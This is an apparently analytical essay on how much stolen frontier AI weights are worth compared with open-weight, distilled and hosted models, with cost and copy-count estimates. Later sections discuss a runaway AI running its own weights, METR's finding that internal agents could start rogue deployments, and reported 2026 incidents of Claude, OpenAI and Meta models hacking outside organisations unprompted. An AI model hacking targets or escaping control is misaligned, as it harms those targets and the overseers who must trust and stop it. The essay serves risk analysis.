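- **L3:** If a model reaches the level of the leading closed ones in any of the four areas, DeepSeek can publish the weights only if its analysis shows a safety margin below critical thresholds.

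An L1 model cannot narrow the gap in dangerous skills, because a better one is already freely available. The strictest rule applies to models that would close the gap completely. If DeepSeek enforces it, the company's open-weight models could stay close to the frontier in most subjects but well behind it in hacking. That would make stolen weights more valuable to hackers, and the weights DeepSeek held back would also become worth stealing.

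However, the effect may be small. The policy relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, which gives DeepSeek a lot of discretion. It also doesn't bind Moonshot or Z.ai, whose models have been the strongest open-weight models in most of the recent tests. If either company publishes a model with stronger hacking skills, the standard for L1 rises, and DeepSeek can release a model that would previously have been L2.

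The Chinese government could impose a stricter rule on all Chinese AI companies. Observers have expected it to do so since January 2025 (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*), but the companies have continued to publish weights.

### How distillation differs from copying weights

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token before it picks one. A company that distils its own model can train the student to match all those probabilities. An outsider usually sees only the text, so it fine-tunes the student to predict the tokens the teacher chose, as Stanford did on a small scale with Alpaca.

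Even a large collection of answers is cheap compared with a training run. Anthropic says MiniMax alone extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. If each was 1,000 tokens long, the total would be 13 billion tokens, which would cost about $390,000 at an assumed $30 per million. Thirteen billion tokens is only 0.04% of the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro. The student model must therefore get most of its general knowledge from its own pre-training, which somebody has to pay for. A rogue actor could avoid that cost by starting with an open-weight model, but it would still need chips for the fine-tuning.

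A student model also learns only from the answers it receives. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this may explain Kimi K3's uneven results. Michael Kratsios, a US official, has accused Moonshot of training the model on answers from Claude Fable. Anthropic's service blocks advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain few examples of advanced hacking. This explanation is plausible but untested, and Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking. A developer can also teach hacking without a teacher model, through reinforcement learning, because a program can check whether an attack worked. Someone who steals the weights gets the hacking skill even if the service blocks requests to use it.

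The two methods also leave different traces. A thief with the weights can use them without sending the developer anything. Someone distilling a closed model can either send it a huge number of requests, which its developer can record and analyse, or buy conversations that other people have had with it. According to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026), buying conversations is harder to stop than direct requests. The student's weights are new, so unlike an exact copy, they can't prove where its abilities came from.

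### The US advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI published an advisory on distillation. In its title, they accuse AI companies based in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The advisory names six of these companies: Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, StepFun and Z.ai.

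According to MeriTalk, the agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, in millions of interactions with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory lists the models each company targeted and how the company disguised its requests. The agencies also think the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

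The advisory followed months of similar accusations. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that Chinese companies were using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" for distillation, according to Mahmood's testimony to the same committee. Kratsios repeated the charge in a White House memo in April, and the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. After the September advisory, China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to restrict Chinese AI models, according to Martindale.

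SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies as calling distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. The number of tokens can't settle this claim, because a small amount of well-chosen text late in training can change a model's behaviour greatly. A better test would be whether Chinese models fall behind when distillation becomes harder. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, believes this has started to happen because OpenAI and Anthropic have improved their defences. Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't show this so far, though the model was released in December and may have learned from answers collected much earlier.

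### What the developer's own service offers

A customer who uses a model through its developer's service needs no chips or engineers and gets each new version as soon as it comes out. A criminal who needs ordinary-looking text or code may therefore have no reason to steal the weights.

The developer still controls access to a model used through the service, and UK AISI points out that monitoring, filters and bans all depend on that control. The developer can also cut off access altogether, as Anthropic could when a chat group gained unauthorised access to Mythos in April. The service also doesn't include unreleased models, which a state trying to speed up its AI research would want most.

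These controls don't always keep people out. According to ASIS International, a US House of Representatives committee found that Chinese users and firms still got in through proxies, resellers and overseas intermediaries after American developers tightened access. But someone who gets in still has to use a model that refuses some requests, and can lose access at any moment. These limits matter less to a company collecting harmless answers for distillation than to a group in the middle of an attack.

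Open-weight models have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved developing attacks. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the US models did, and anyone who runs the weights can remove its remaining refusals. UK AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

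| | Stolen weights | Open-weight model | Distilled model | Developer's service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Same as the original | Usually 3 to 8 months behind | Uneven, weakest where the teacher refuses | Same as the original, except for blocked requests |
| Access to unreleased models | Possible | No | No | No |
| What the user pays for | Chips for inference | Chips for inference | Answers, training and chips for inference | Tokens |
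| Can the developer watch or stop it? | No | No | Only during the collection of answers | Yes |

A rogue actor that doesn't steal weights therefore has to choose between the best model with its developer's controls and a weaker model without them. Stealing the weights gives it the best model without the controls, which is most valuable for tasks that developers block and open-weight models still do badly. Advanced hacking is the clearest example in the 2026 tests.

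### A smaller prize and a shorter lead

The short lag of open-weight models suggests that stolen weights aren't worth much. It also suggests that legitimate actors lose most of the advantage they get from expensive training even if nobody steals anything.

Less than seven months after xAI released Grok 4, Moonshot published Kimi K2.5, which scores 148.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index compared with 147.4 for Grok 4, effectively a tie given the margins of error. Epoch AI estimates that K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about one eighty-sixth of its speculative estimate for Grok 4. At DeepSeek's cost per FLOP for V3, training K2.5 would cost about $10 million, compared with perhaps a few hundred million for Grok 4. Somebody who stole Grok 4 on the day of its release would have had less than seven months before an equally good model was free to download, though xAI's own advantage over anyone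 who could run K2.5 lasted no longer.

Free models are good enough for most of what a rogue actor might do with stolen weights, but not for some of the worst uses. A fraudster could use Kimi K2.5, whereas a group that wanted to break into well-defended systems in the summer of 2026 would have found no free model close to the best closed ones.

UK AISI describes the months before open-weight models catch up as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before everyone has similar abilities. A thief who steals a new model gets those abilities during that time, and could do serious harm with a lead of even four months. When a developer publishes weights, by contrast, defenders can download them too.

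The second conclusion weakens the optimistic argument about computing power more than the first does. If a free model can match an expensive one within months, legitimate actors can't rely on better models for a lasting advantage, even with perfect security. They can still use their months in the lead, and they can still run far more copies than a rogue actor.

That could change if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights or American developers prevented distillation. The advantage from training a model would then last longer, but so would a thief's advantage over everyone who had to wait for a free one.

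## How long a stolen model keeps its value

A stolen model gets no updates from its developer, while other companies keep releasing better and cheaper models. Its advantage over free models therefore lasts only a limited time, and the thief spends part of that time getting the model to work.

### Counting the useful months

Suppose a free model catches up with a closed one m months after the closed one's release. Somebody who steals the closed model on release day and needs s months to set it up has m − s months in which it beats anything they could download. Stealing it u months before release adds those months:

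useful months = u + m − s

u is negative if the model is stolen after release. The table uses lags typical of 2026: four months in general and seven months for hacking. The set-up times are guesses.

| Theft | u | m | s | Useful months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On release day | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Two months after release | −2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Three months before release | 3 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Three months before release, for hacking | 3 | 7 | 1 | 9 |
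| Three months before release, unusual design | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

A thief gains most by stealing a model early, but can lose all of that gain if the model has an unpublished design that takes months to get running.

The four-month lag may be an underestimate for the best current models, because it is based on models that open-weight models have already matched. At their recent pace, open-weight models would need about seven months to close the 8-point gap that Edwards and Emberson found.

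### Cheaper answers

A newer model can also make a stolen one pointless by doing the same work for less money. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47% a quarter on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, the cost after a year is about 8% (0.53⁴) of the original, a 13-fold fall.

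In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on the science test GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the price of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three to a thousand a year, depending on the benchmark and the level.

The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at 66% a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance. A thief pays for chips rather than the developer's price, so not all of the early drop affects them.

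But a thief's own costs fall much more slowly than the market price. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, projects that a dollar will buy about 1.4 times as much computation each year. If nothing else improves, a task that costs the thief $1,000 on the day of the theft will cost about $710 a year later. If market prices fall at Roodman and Bye's average rate, the cheapest equally capable model would by then do the same task for about $77. Better software for running the model would also lower the thief's costs, but probably not enough to close this ninefold gap.

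*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) uses the same trend to argue that open-weight models threaten the leading developers less than they seem to, because newer leading models are cheaper to run at any given level of performance. Once a stolen model is no longer new, it likewise costs more to run than a newer leading model that performs equally well.

A stolen model also soon loses its advantage over open models that can run on a home graphics card. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best of these are a year or less behind the frontier. A criminal who could wait a year might not need to steal a model or use a data-centre server to run it.

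The training cost a thief avoids by stealing a model also falls each year, but probably more slowly than the 13-fold annual drop Roodman and Bye measured in the price of answers. Developers make answers cheaper partly by training smaller models on more text, which can raise the cost of training. If better methods halve the computation needed every eight months, as they did up to 2023, and chips improve at Dean's rate, matching a $500 million model would cost about $126 million after one year and $32 million after two.

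Falling market prices for answers limit how much of the training cost a thief can get back by using the model. Suppose a thief uses a stolen model for work that would cost $100 million a year at market prices, and spends $37 million a year on chips to run it. At first the thief saves money at a rate of $63 million a year. If the market price falls 13-fold a year and the thief's costs stay the same, buying answers becomes cheaper than running the stolen model after a little under five months. By then the thief has saved about $10 million, or 2% of the developer's training cost.

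This calculation covers only work that the thief could have paid a service to do, so it excludes the value of a stolen model for work that every service refuses.

### Old models can still do harm

A model's relative value is its advantage over the models other people have, and its absolute value is what it enables its user to do. Selling access to a model depends almost entirely on relative value, but an attack with an outdated model can still succeed if the target's defenses haven't improved.

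*AI 2027*, a scenario of future AI development published in April 2025, contains an extreme example. In July 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of its best model. Outside testers train it further on public data about biological weapons, and it then gives amateurs alarmingly good instructions for designing one. The government believes that terrorists with the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. A stolen copy of Agent-3-mini would be no less dangerous because OpenBrain already has a better model. The scenario illustrates why a stolen model's age might not matter, but it isn't evidence that a cheap model will have such abilities.

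A stolen model's absolute value falls as defences improve, which should happen faster in some fields than in others. A browser flaw that the model finds is useless for attacks once people install the fix, although the model can look for others. Protecting a population against a new disease could take much longer, because it may require a vaccine and factories to make it. The model's hacking skills could therefore lose much of their value within months, while its knowledge of biological weapons could stay dangerous for years.

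Once a free model can do the same harm, the theft has only made that harm possible earlier, by the number of useful months in the formula. Those months matter very little if the attack takes a year to organise.

### Using a stolen model to build the next one

A thief could use a stolen model to develop its successor, which is the best reason to doubt that stolen models lose their value quickly. If the model helps discover a better training method, the method stays useful after the model is out of date. The thief can also have the model write training data or keep training the stolen weights.

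This is why Banerjee sees decent value in stealing an unreleased model that makes AI research five times as fast. *AI 2027* describes such speed-ups with a multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, researchers who use AI improve their methods as much in one week as they would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier applies only to methods, which the scenario credits with about half of AI progress. The other half comes from using more computation. A multiplier of five would therefore make overall progress about three times as fast:

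½ × 5 + ½ × 1 = 3

Banerjee thinks a theft of this kind would make it dramatically easier for a lagging country to leapfrog its rivals. But the developer would still have the model. With its help, the developer would make 30 months' worth of ordinary progress in methods in six months. A thief with equal resources would make the same progress and stay just as far behind. Without AI help, the thief would have made only six months' progress and fallen another 24 months behind. The theft is very valuable in this example because it stops the gap from growing, but it doesn't put the thief ahead. It is worth less to a country that already has a decent research model of its own.

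The theft in *AI 2027* has a similar result. In mid-2026, China's leading developer, the fictional DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain. Chinese officials believe they may get only one chance to steal a model. They can take Agent-1, which makes research 50% faster, or wait for a better model and risk OpenBrain's security becoming too strong to breach. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, an unreleased model that triples the pace of research.

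By August, DeepCent has tested the stolen model, started using it and trained it further. DeepCent is now only two months behind OpenBrain, but is still progressing at half OpenBrain's pace, "mainly due to the compute deficit".

DeepCent's lag is now shorter in months, but the company is further behind in research because research has become much faster. Six months at Agent-1's multiplier of 1.5 equal nine months of ordinary progress in methods. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 10 in June 2027 to 25 in August, so its two-month lead amounts to between 20 and 50 months of ordinary progress. OpenBrain also had a successor to Agent-2 by March, a month after the theft.

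Dean's forecast, a supplement to the scenario, explains why a shortage of chips is such a handicap. It gives this breakdown of the leading company's computing at the end of 2027:

| Use of computing | Share |
|---|---|
| Research experiments | 35% |
| Generating training data | 22% |
| Training runs | 20% |
| Serving customers | 13% |
| Running AI researchers | 6% |
| Monitoring | 4% |

A rogue actor can use stolen weights to run AI researchers, and 6% of the company's computing is enough to run them. But experiments, data generation and training together take almost 13 times as much. Dean gives AI researchers a small share because more of them would produce more ideas than the company could test.

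In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its new model in March 2027, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed, but its progress in methods becomes only four times as fast. DeepCent has about half OpenBrain's computing power, so it can run roughly half as many experiments, which fits its half-speed progress.

These numbers come from a forecast, and Dean calls this part of it "a best guess". It may understate how much a lack of chips would hold a thief back. Dean estimated that experiments took 4% of OpenAI's computing in 2024 and training runs took 40%. Denain and Wu later estimated a far smaller share for the final training runs of released models. Unreleased training runs could account for some of the difference, but research probably needed far more computing than Dean assumed. If so, the lack of chips would hold a thief back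 even before AI did most of the research.

The handicap would be smaller if the stolen model were very good at choosing experiments, because the thief would need to run fewer of them. In the scenario, Agent-2 is almost as good as top experts at running experiments, but only as good as a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist at deciding what to study.

A thief also needs a serious AI project to benefit from the research speed-up. In *AI 2027*, Russia regularly steals American research methods but has no notable project that could use them. The speed-up is therefore a strong reason to expect a stolen model to keep its value for a few states, but a weak one for criminals.

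### What Anthropic gave up for security

Developers would have little reason to slow down to protect weights that were worth little to a thief. In November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, which is how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no security or safety incident prompted the decision.

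Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference to alignment and other safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. However, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the model built by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, predicts that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic held back one pre-training run but continued its other research and development, which is most of the work that leads to better models.

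If that estimate is right, Anthropic gave up about a twentieth of six weeks' progress. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, so investors don't seem to have seen much of a loss either.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have lost even less from the delay, because it might have just finished pre-training other models and planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a pretence. Either way, the delay shows that Anthropic thought better protection was worth some sacrifice, but not how much more the company would have given up. It also can't be used to measure the value of the weights alone, because part of its purpose was better alignment.

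Another of Amodei's proposals could make stolen weights more valuable. It would require a developer with a much more capable new model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that applying a 60- to 90-day wait to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

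A thief could ignore a rule that made developers wait 90 days before using a new model for research. Someone who stole the model at the start of the wait and set it up in a month could use it for research for two months before its developer did. The rule might still be worth having, but it would make good security more important.

### Whether perfect security is worth the price

Postponing one training run is a small sacrifice compared with protecting everything a developer knows. In early 2025, Brundage described the argument that such protection would cost too much, then explained why that was not a reason to give up on security.

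The main drawback of tighter security is slower research. Some employees can contribute less if they can't use the weights. If a company divides up information about its methods, fewer people can spot a mistake or suggest an improvement. Requiring security clearances for everyone would exclude many of the non-citizens on whom American AI companies depend.

Brundage considers a security measure that slows research or product development by 50%. A company with a four-month lead would then make half a month's progress for every month its closest rival made, and the lead that the measure was supposed to protect would be gone in eight months.

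Brundage replies that developers can protect the weights of their most capable models without trying to keep every secret. An employee can remember a research idea and pass it on in a sentence or two, so stopping such leaks would probably be too expensive. Weights take up terabytes, and almost nobody needs direct access to them, even for research, so a developer can guard them much more closely without disrupting most work. Governments could pay for some of the necessary technology, since many companies would benefit from it.

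One objection to guarding weights is that it is pointless if a rival can soon build something similar, as DeepSeek supposedly did by matching OpenAI's o1 for a few million dollars. Brundage answers that DeepSeek's full cost was far higher, that its model still trailed OpenAI's best on various benchmarks, and that some future models will cost billions of dollars or perform very sensitive tasks. The objection has since grown stronger, except for hacking and for unreleased models that speed up research.

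Brundage's goal is to make stealing a model much more expensive than recreating it. A lower standard would be enough for many models, because theft stops being worthwhile once it costs more than the copy will be worth while it is useful. Brundage mentions that Stuxnet, a cyberattack that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment programme, reportedly cost about a billion dollars. Few states would spend that much for six months' use of a slightly better model. A state with plenty of chips might do so for a model that greatly accelerated its AI research, since it would keep the results after the model was obsolete.

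## How much theft narrows the lead of legitimate actors

Stealing a model gives a thief the model's quality but no additional chips. How much theft reduces the lead of legitimate actors can be estimated from two numbers, one for the quality of the model and one for how many copies are run.

### Quality and copies

The number of copies each side can run is

copies = compute ÷ compute per copy

Quality is harder to express as a number. One way is to ask how many copies of the best free model it takes to do the work of one copy of the developer's best model. If the answer is q, the developer's lead over a rogue actor that uses the free model is

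lead = q × (developer's copies ÷ rogue actor's copies)

When the rogue actor steals the developer's model, q falls to 1. If the stolen model needs as much compute per copy as the free one did, the ratio of copies stays the same, so theft divides the lead by the value q had before the theft.

This calculation includes only running costs, because the thief never paid for training and the developer had already paid for it before using the model for defence. But the developer also needs about half its compute to work on its next model, while the thief can use every chip for inference. Research therefore roughly halves the number of copies the developer can run, whether or not anyone steals its model.

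The calculation also assumes that both sides run the model equally efficiently. It overstates the developer's advantage by assuming that the developer can use all its inference compute for defence, and understates it by assuming that nobody helps the developer.

This comparison uses OpenAI as the example developer. By Epoch AI's median estimate, half of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was about 870,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of roughly 630,000 to 1.1 million. That is enough to run 6.1 million copies at the efficiency SemiAnalysis measured for Kimi K2.6 with short prompts.

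Counting in H100-equivalents adds some error, because the unit in Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) reflects a chip's peak speed rather than how many copies of a model it can serve. A thousand H100-equivalents can run about 7,000 copies of K2.6 on B200 chips but only about 4,000 on H200s. If the two sides have different chips, this alone could make the ratio of copies wrong by a factor of nearly two.

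### What a better model is worth in copies

Tests of free and closed models give a rough value for q. Suppose a free model succeeds at a task with probability f and the best closed model succeeds with probability p. If attempts are independent and somebody can check the results, the number of attempts the free model needs to match one attempt by the closed model is

q = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − f)

In CAISI's ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 460 points higher than DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which means its odds of success on a given task are about 12 times as high. On a hard task that V4-Pro solves 1% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 11% of the time, and q is about 12. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, q is only about 4.

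The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 gives a similar figure for hacking. K3 completed one of ten attacks on a simulated network, and the two best American models completed six and seven. That puts q between 9 and 11, although one success in ten attempts is a very imprecise measure of K3's ability. A value of 10 is reasonable for hard tasks.

However, K3 exploited none of the 41 flaws in the same institutes' other test, where the best American models averaged 20. No value of q can describe that result, because ten or ten thousand copies of a model that always fails will also fail. (K3 might have succeeded eventually with more attempts, but the test gives no reason to count on it.)

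Running more copies of a worse, free model can make up for its lower quality only on tasks it sometimes gets right. A rogue actor with ten times as many chips could do those tasks without the stolen weights. But if the free model can't do a task at all, theft gives the rogue actor an ability that no number of chips could.

### The ratio in three cases

The table applies the calculation to three rogue actors, with q equal to 10 before theft. The figure of a thousand H100-equivalents for the runaway AI system is invented, chosen because that is enough to run several thousand copies.

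| | Criminal group with one server | State | Runaway AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 18 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Copies it can run | 128 | 700,000 | 7,000 |
| Developer's copies for each rogue copy, before theft | 48,000 | 8.7 | No rogue copies |
| Developer's copies for each rogue copy, after theft | 48,000 | 8.7 | 870 |
| Lead including quality, before theft | 480,000 | 87 | No rogue copies |
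| Lead including quality, after theft | 48,000 | 8.7 | 870 |

Even with the stolen model, the criminal group can't match the developer's total output, which is still 48,000 times larger. But the group isn't trying to match it, and the ratio is of little use in judging whether the group's 128 copies could carry out one attack. Theft matters to the group mainly if a free model can't carry out that attack.

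For the state, if legal and safety limits made each legitimate chip only a fifth as useful as a rogue one, the theft would cut the developer's lead from a factor of about 17 to 1.7. An optimist could reasonably rely on a lead of 17, but 1.7 is within the error of the estimates.

A state could realistically have 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents. The site cost an estimated $6.4 billion, and its computing equipment uses 170 megawatts. OpenAI could run nearly 11 copies of the model for each copy that site could run.

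A large country also has more than one data centre. Dean forecast in April 2025 that China would keep about 12% of the world's AI compute through 2027 and increasingly combine it in a single national project, while the leading company's share would grow to between 15% and 20%. If the company used half of its compute for inference, that would be at most 10% of the world's total, so China could run more copies. The company would then lead only in model quality, and theft would remove that lead. China would lose its lead in copies if the other legitimate actors joined the company, since Americans would control most of the remaining 88%.

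### An AI system that runs its own weights

The runaway AI system is different because theft doesn't improve its quality, since its weights are the same inside the developer's data centre as outside. If it gets a copy out, the number of rogue copies beyond the developer's control rises from zero to however many the system can find hardware for.

At November's prices, renting a thousand H100-equivalents would cost $37 million a year, and the system would have to earn or steal that money. It could avoid the rent by hijacking machines, but their owners would want them back, and scattered machines are poorly suited to running a large model.

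Seven thousand copies are far too few to rival humanity in numbers, which is the danger that Cold Takes describes. Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, which could run about 110 million copies of K2.6 at the efficiency used here. Even if an AI had seized every AI chip on Earth, people would have outnumbered its copies by more than 70 to one, though copies can run around the clock and larger systems can run more of them per chip. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, it could run about three billion copies at the end of 2028, without any improvement in efficiency.

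To compete with its developer on scale, the system would have to control a large part of that stock, which seems much harder than surviving. A few copies spread over several countries could be very difficult to eliminate, as criminal hacking groups are. But copies become easier to notice as they multiply, and the owners of the chips have a strong incentive to look for them. If the system controlled 1% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025, OpenAI would still have more than five copies for each of the system's own. The model therefore offers some reassurance about a runaway system that tries to match its developer's scale, but very little about one that stays small.

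METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed how close such a system was to being possible. METR examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to each company's most capable internal models. It assessed whether the agents could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It expected the robustness they could plausibly achieve to increase substantially within months.

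A rogue deployment can run on the developer's own chips, so METR's conclusion doesn't imply that the agents could have copied their weights to anyone else's chips. The assessment also depended on the companies' cooperation. They could redact non-public information or leave the project without a public announcement, but the final report didn't need their approval.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) finds that self-replication is becoming possible on cheaper hardware, but that an AI acting on its own initiative faces barriers it would not face if a person had deliberately deployed it.

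### The attacks disclosed in July 2026

Current models have since broken into outside companies without anyone telling them to. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78* reports that after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during testing, Anthropic checked its own records and found that several Claude models had hacked three organisations, starting as early as April. A later issue reports that Meta found its models had done the same.

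They don't seem to have involved a loss of weights. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports no copying of weights out of the company, though it never states outright that none left. It says OpenAI quarantined the weights of the internal model behind most of the activity and is tightening access to weights in general.

No outside investigator has confirmed the point either. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. The investigators had access to about 1,300 records of the agents’ actions and reasoning, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security breach from the inquiry.

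On the available evidence, the agents worked from OpenAI's own machines, so OpenAI could stop them by ending the test runs once it noticed them. It could not have stopped a copy running elsewhere that way.

### The optimists' reply

An optimist can answer that theft removes only the part of the lead that was temporary anyway. The developer can still run more copies than the thief, and it can train a better model while the thief has only the old one.

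The lead in copies may grow. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing capacity increased about fourfold in each of the last two years, and the company planned to triple its spending on compute in 2026. If OpenAI's capacity quadrupled again, a state that stayed at 100,000 H100-equivalents would face 8.7 copies for each of its own at first and about 35 a year later. States can build more data centres, but the one at Horinger suggests a slower pace. Epoch AI projects that it will grow by about three-quarters in well over a year, reaching 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

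The developer's lead in quality also returns. CAISI put V4-Pro eight months behind the best closed models. If eight months of progress multiply the odds of success by about 12, the odds improve by about 37% a month. On hard tasks, the developer's current model would then be worth about 1.9 copies of the stolen one after two months, 3.5 after four months and 6.6 after six. A little over seven months after the theft, the state's disadvantage would return to its original size, unless the state had stolen another model or improved the one it had.

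This is a good reply if the contest is long. A company that wants to stay ahead in research, or a government worried that a rival will overtake it, can tolerate losing some ground for half a year. Running more copies of a model than the other side is also a large advantage when attackers and defenders compete to find flaws.

Suppose a program contains 100 undiscovered flaws, and the rate at which each side finds any one of them is proportional to its copies multiplied by their quality. The chance that the defenders find a given flaw first is

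lead ÷ (lead + 1)

With the theft, the state would go from finding about one of the 100 flaws first to finding about ten. The criminal group's 128 copies would have only about one chance in 480 of finding any flaw first, even with the stolen model. A big enough lead in copies could protect the program, provided that users install the fixes and the defenders use all their copies to work on the program.

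### Attacks that need few copies

Critics of the optimistic argument can reply that a harmful attack doesn't require a large share of the world's AI. Greenblatt reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. That many copies of K2.6 would fit on six B200 servers, which cost about $4 million a year to rent at November prices. OpenAI's models may well need several times as many chips, especially since the agents that drove the attack used an enormous amount of reasoning, but the 700 agents may not all have been running at once. Either way, a medium-sized criminal organisation could conceivably afford to rent enough chips.

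Legitimate actors gain less from running more copies of a model if defence is slow for reasons unrelated to computing. The Center for AI Safety believes that attackers generally have the advantage, and gives the example of how long a vaccine would take to arrive after somebody released a deadly pathogen. Running 48,000 times as many copies wouldn't shorten the vaccine's clinical trials by much.

Optimists can answer that the developer has the model before the thief does, and can use it to look for flaws in important software or help a government stockpile protective equipment before an attack begins. The head start may be short, but with millions of copies of the model, defenders can search a lot of software in a few weeks.

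That works reasonably well for software that updates itself, but badly for old industrial equipment and worse for biology. Even in software, defenders have so far achieved less than attackers. According to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI's Michael Dalton told a security conference in August that fully automated attacks were already real, but that nobody had demonstrated an equivalent in defence. Anyone relying on the lead in copies is therefore relying partly on a kind of defence that has yet to be demonstrated.

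### Many targets and one attacker

Defenders' lead in copies can disappear quickly because they have to protect every target, while an attacker can choose one. If the developer divides its copies evenly among 870 equally important systems, a runaway AI with a thousand H100-equivalents can match the number of copies defending any one of them. If the developer divides them among only nine, the state has the advantage on whichever one it attacks.

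The effect on the search for flaws is just as large. Suppose the developer spreads its copies over 1,000 programs, and each thief concentrates on one of them. The criminal group would find about two of that program's 100 flaws before the defenders do, the runaway system about 53 and the state about 99. Even two undiscovered flaws may be enough for the criminal group, whose 128 copies looked harmless when the defenders had only one program to protect.

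This probably exaggerates the problem, because much defensive work is reusable. One fix to a widely used program protects everybody who installs it, so the amount of work depends on how many different systems there are, not how many companies use them. Defenders also know which systems are most important and can assign more copies to those. The maker of each program can use AI to protect its own code, so one developer doesn't have to do all the work.

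But the other defenders need access to a good model. After the attack on Hugging Face, its security team tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The models' safety filters blocked the work, so the team used an open-weight model on its own machines, The Record reports. The attacking models had no such restrictions.

In this calculation, a defender in this position has no quality advantage over a thief with a free model. If the thief then steals the best model, each of the thief's copies is worth ten of the defender's. The ratio of copies would stay the same, but the defender would need ten times as many to keep up.

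Developers can fix this more easily than most of the other problems here by giving trusted defenders less restricted versions of their models. Anthropic did so with Mythos. Developers have to grant this access before an attack, because a company under attack has little time to apply for it.

### Chips that customers are already using

OpenAI already uses its inference chips to answer customers' questions, and supply is tight. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30% during the year. If OpenAI could spare only a tenth of its inference compute for defence, it would have 0.87 copies for each of the state's, and after a theft the state's copies would be just as good.

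Some customers are themselves defenders, such as a bank that uses the model to check its own software, so some of the chips committed to customers can still be used for defence. In a serious emergency, a developer could also interrupt its research and use those chips for defence. It would lose money and delay its next model, but it could probably survive this for a few weeks. A year would be harder to survive, because the next model is supposed to restore the lead in quality.

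There are also far more chips outside OpenAI than inside it. Five per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 was about 800,000 H100-equivalents, almost as much as OpenAI used for all its inference. Relatively few companies would have to agree to provide it, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at that time, according to Epoch AI.

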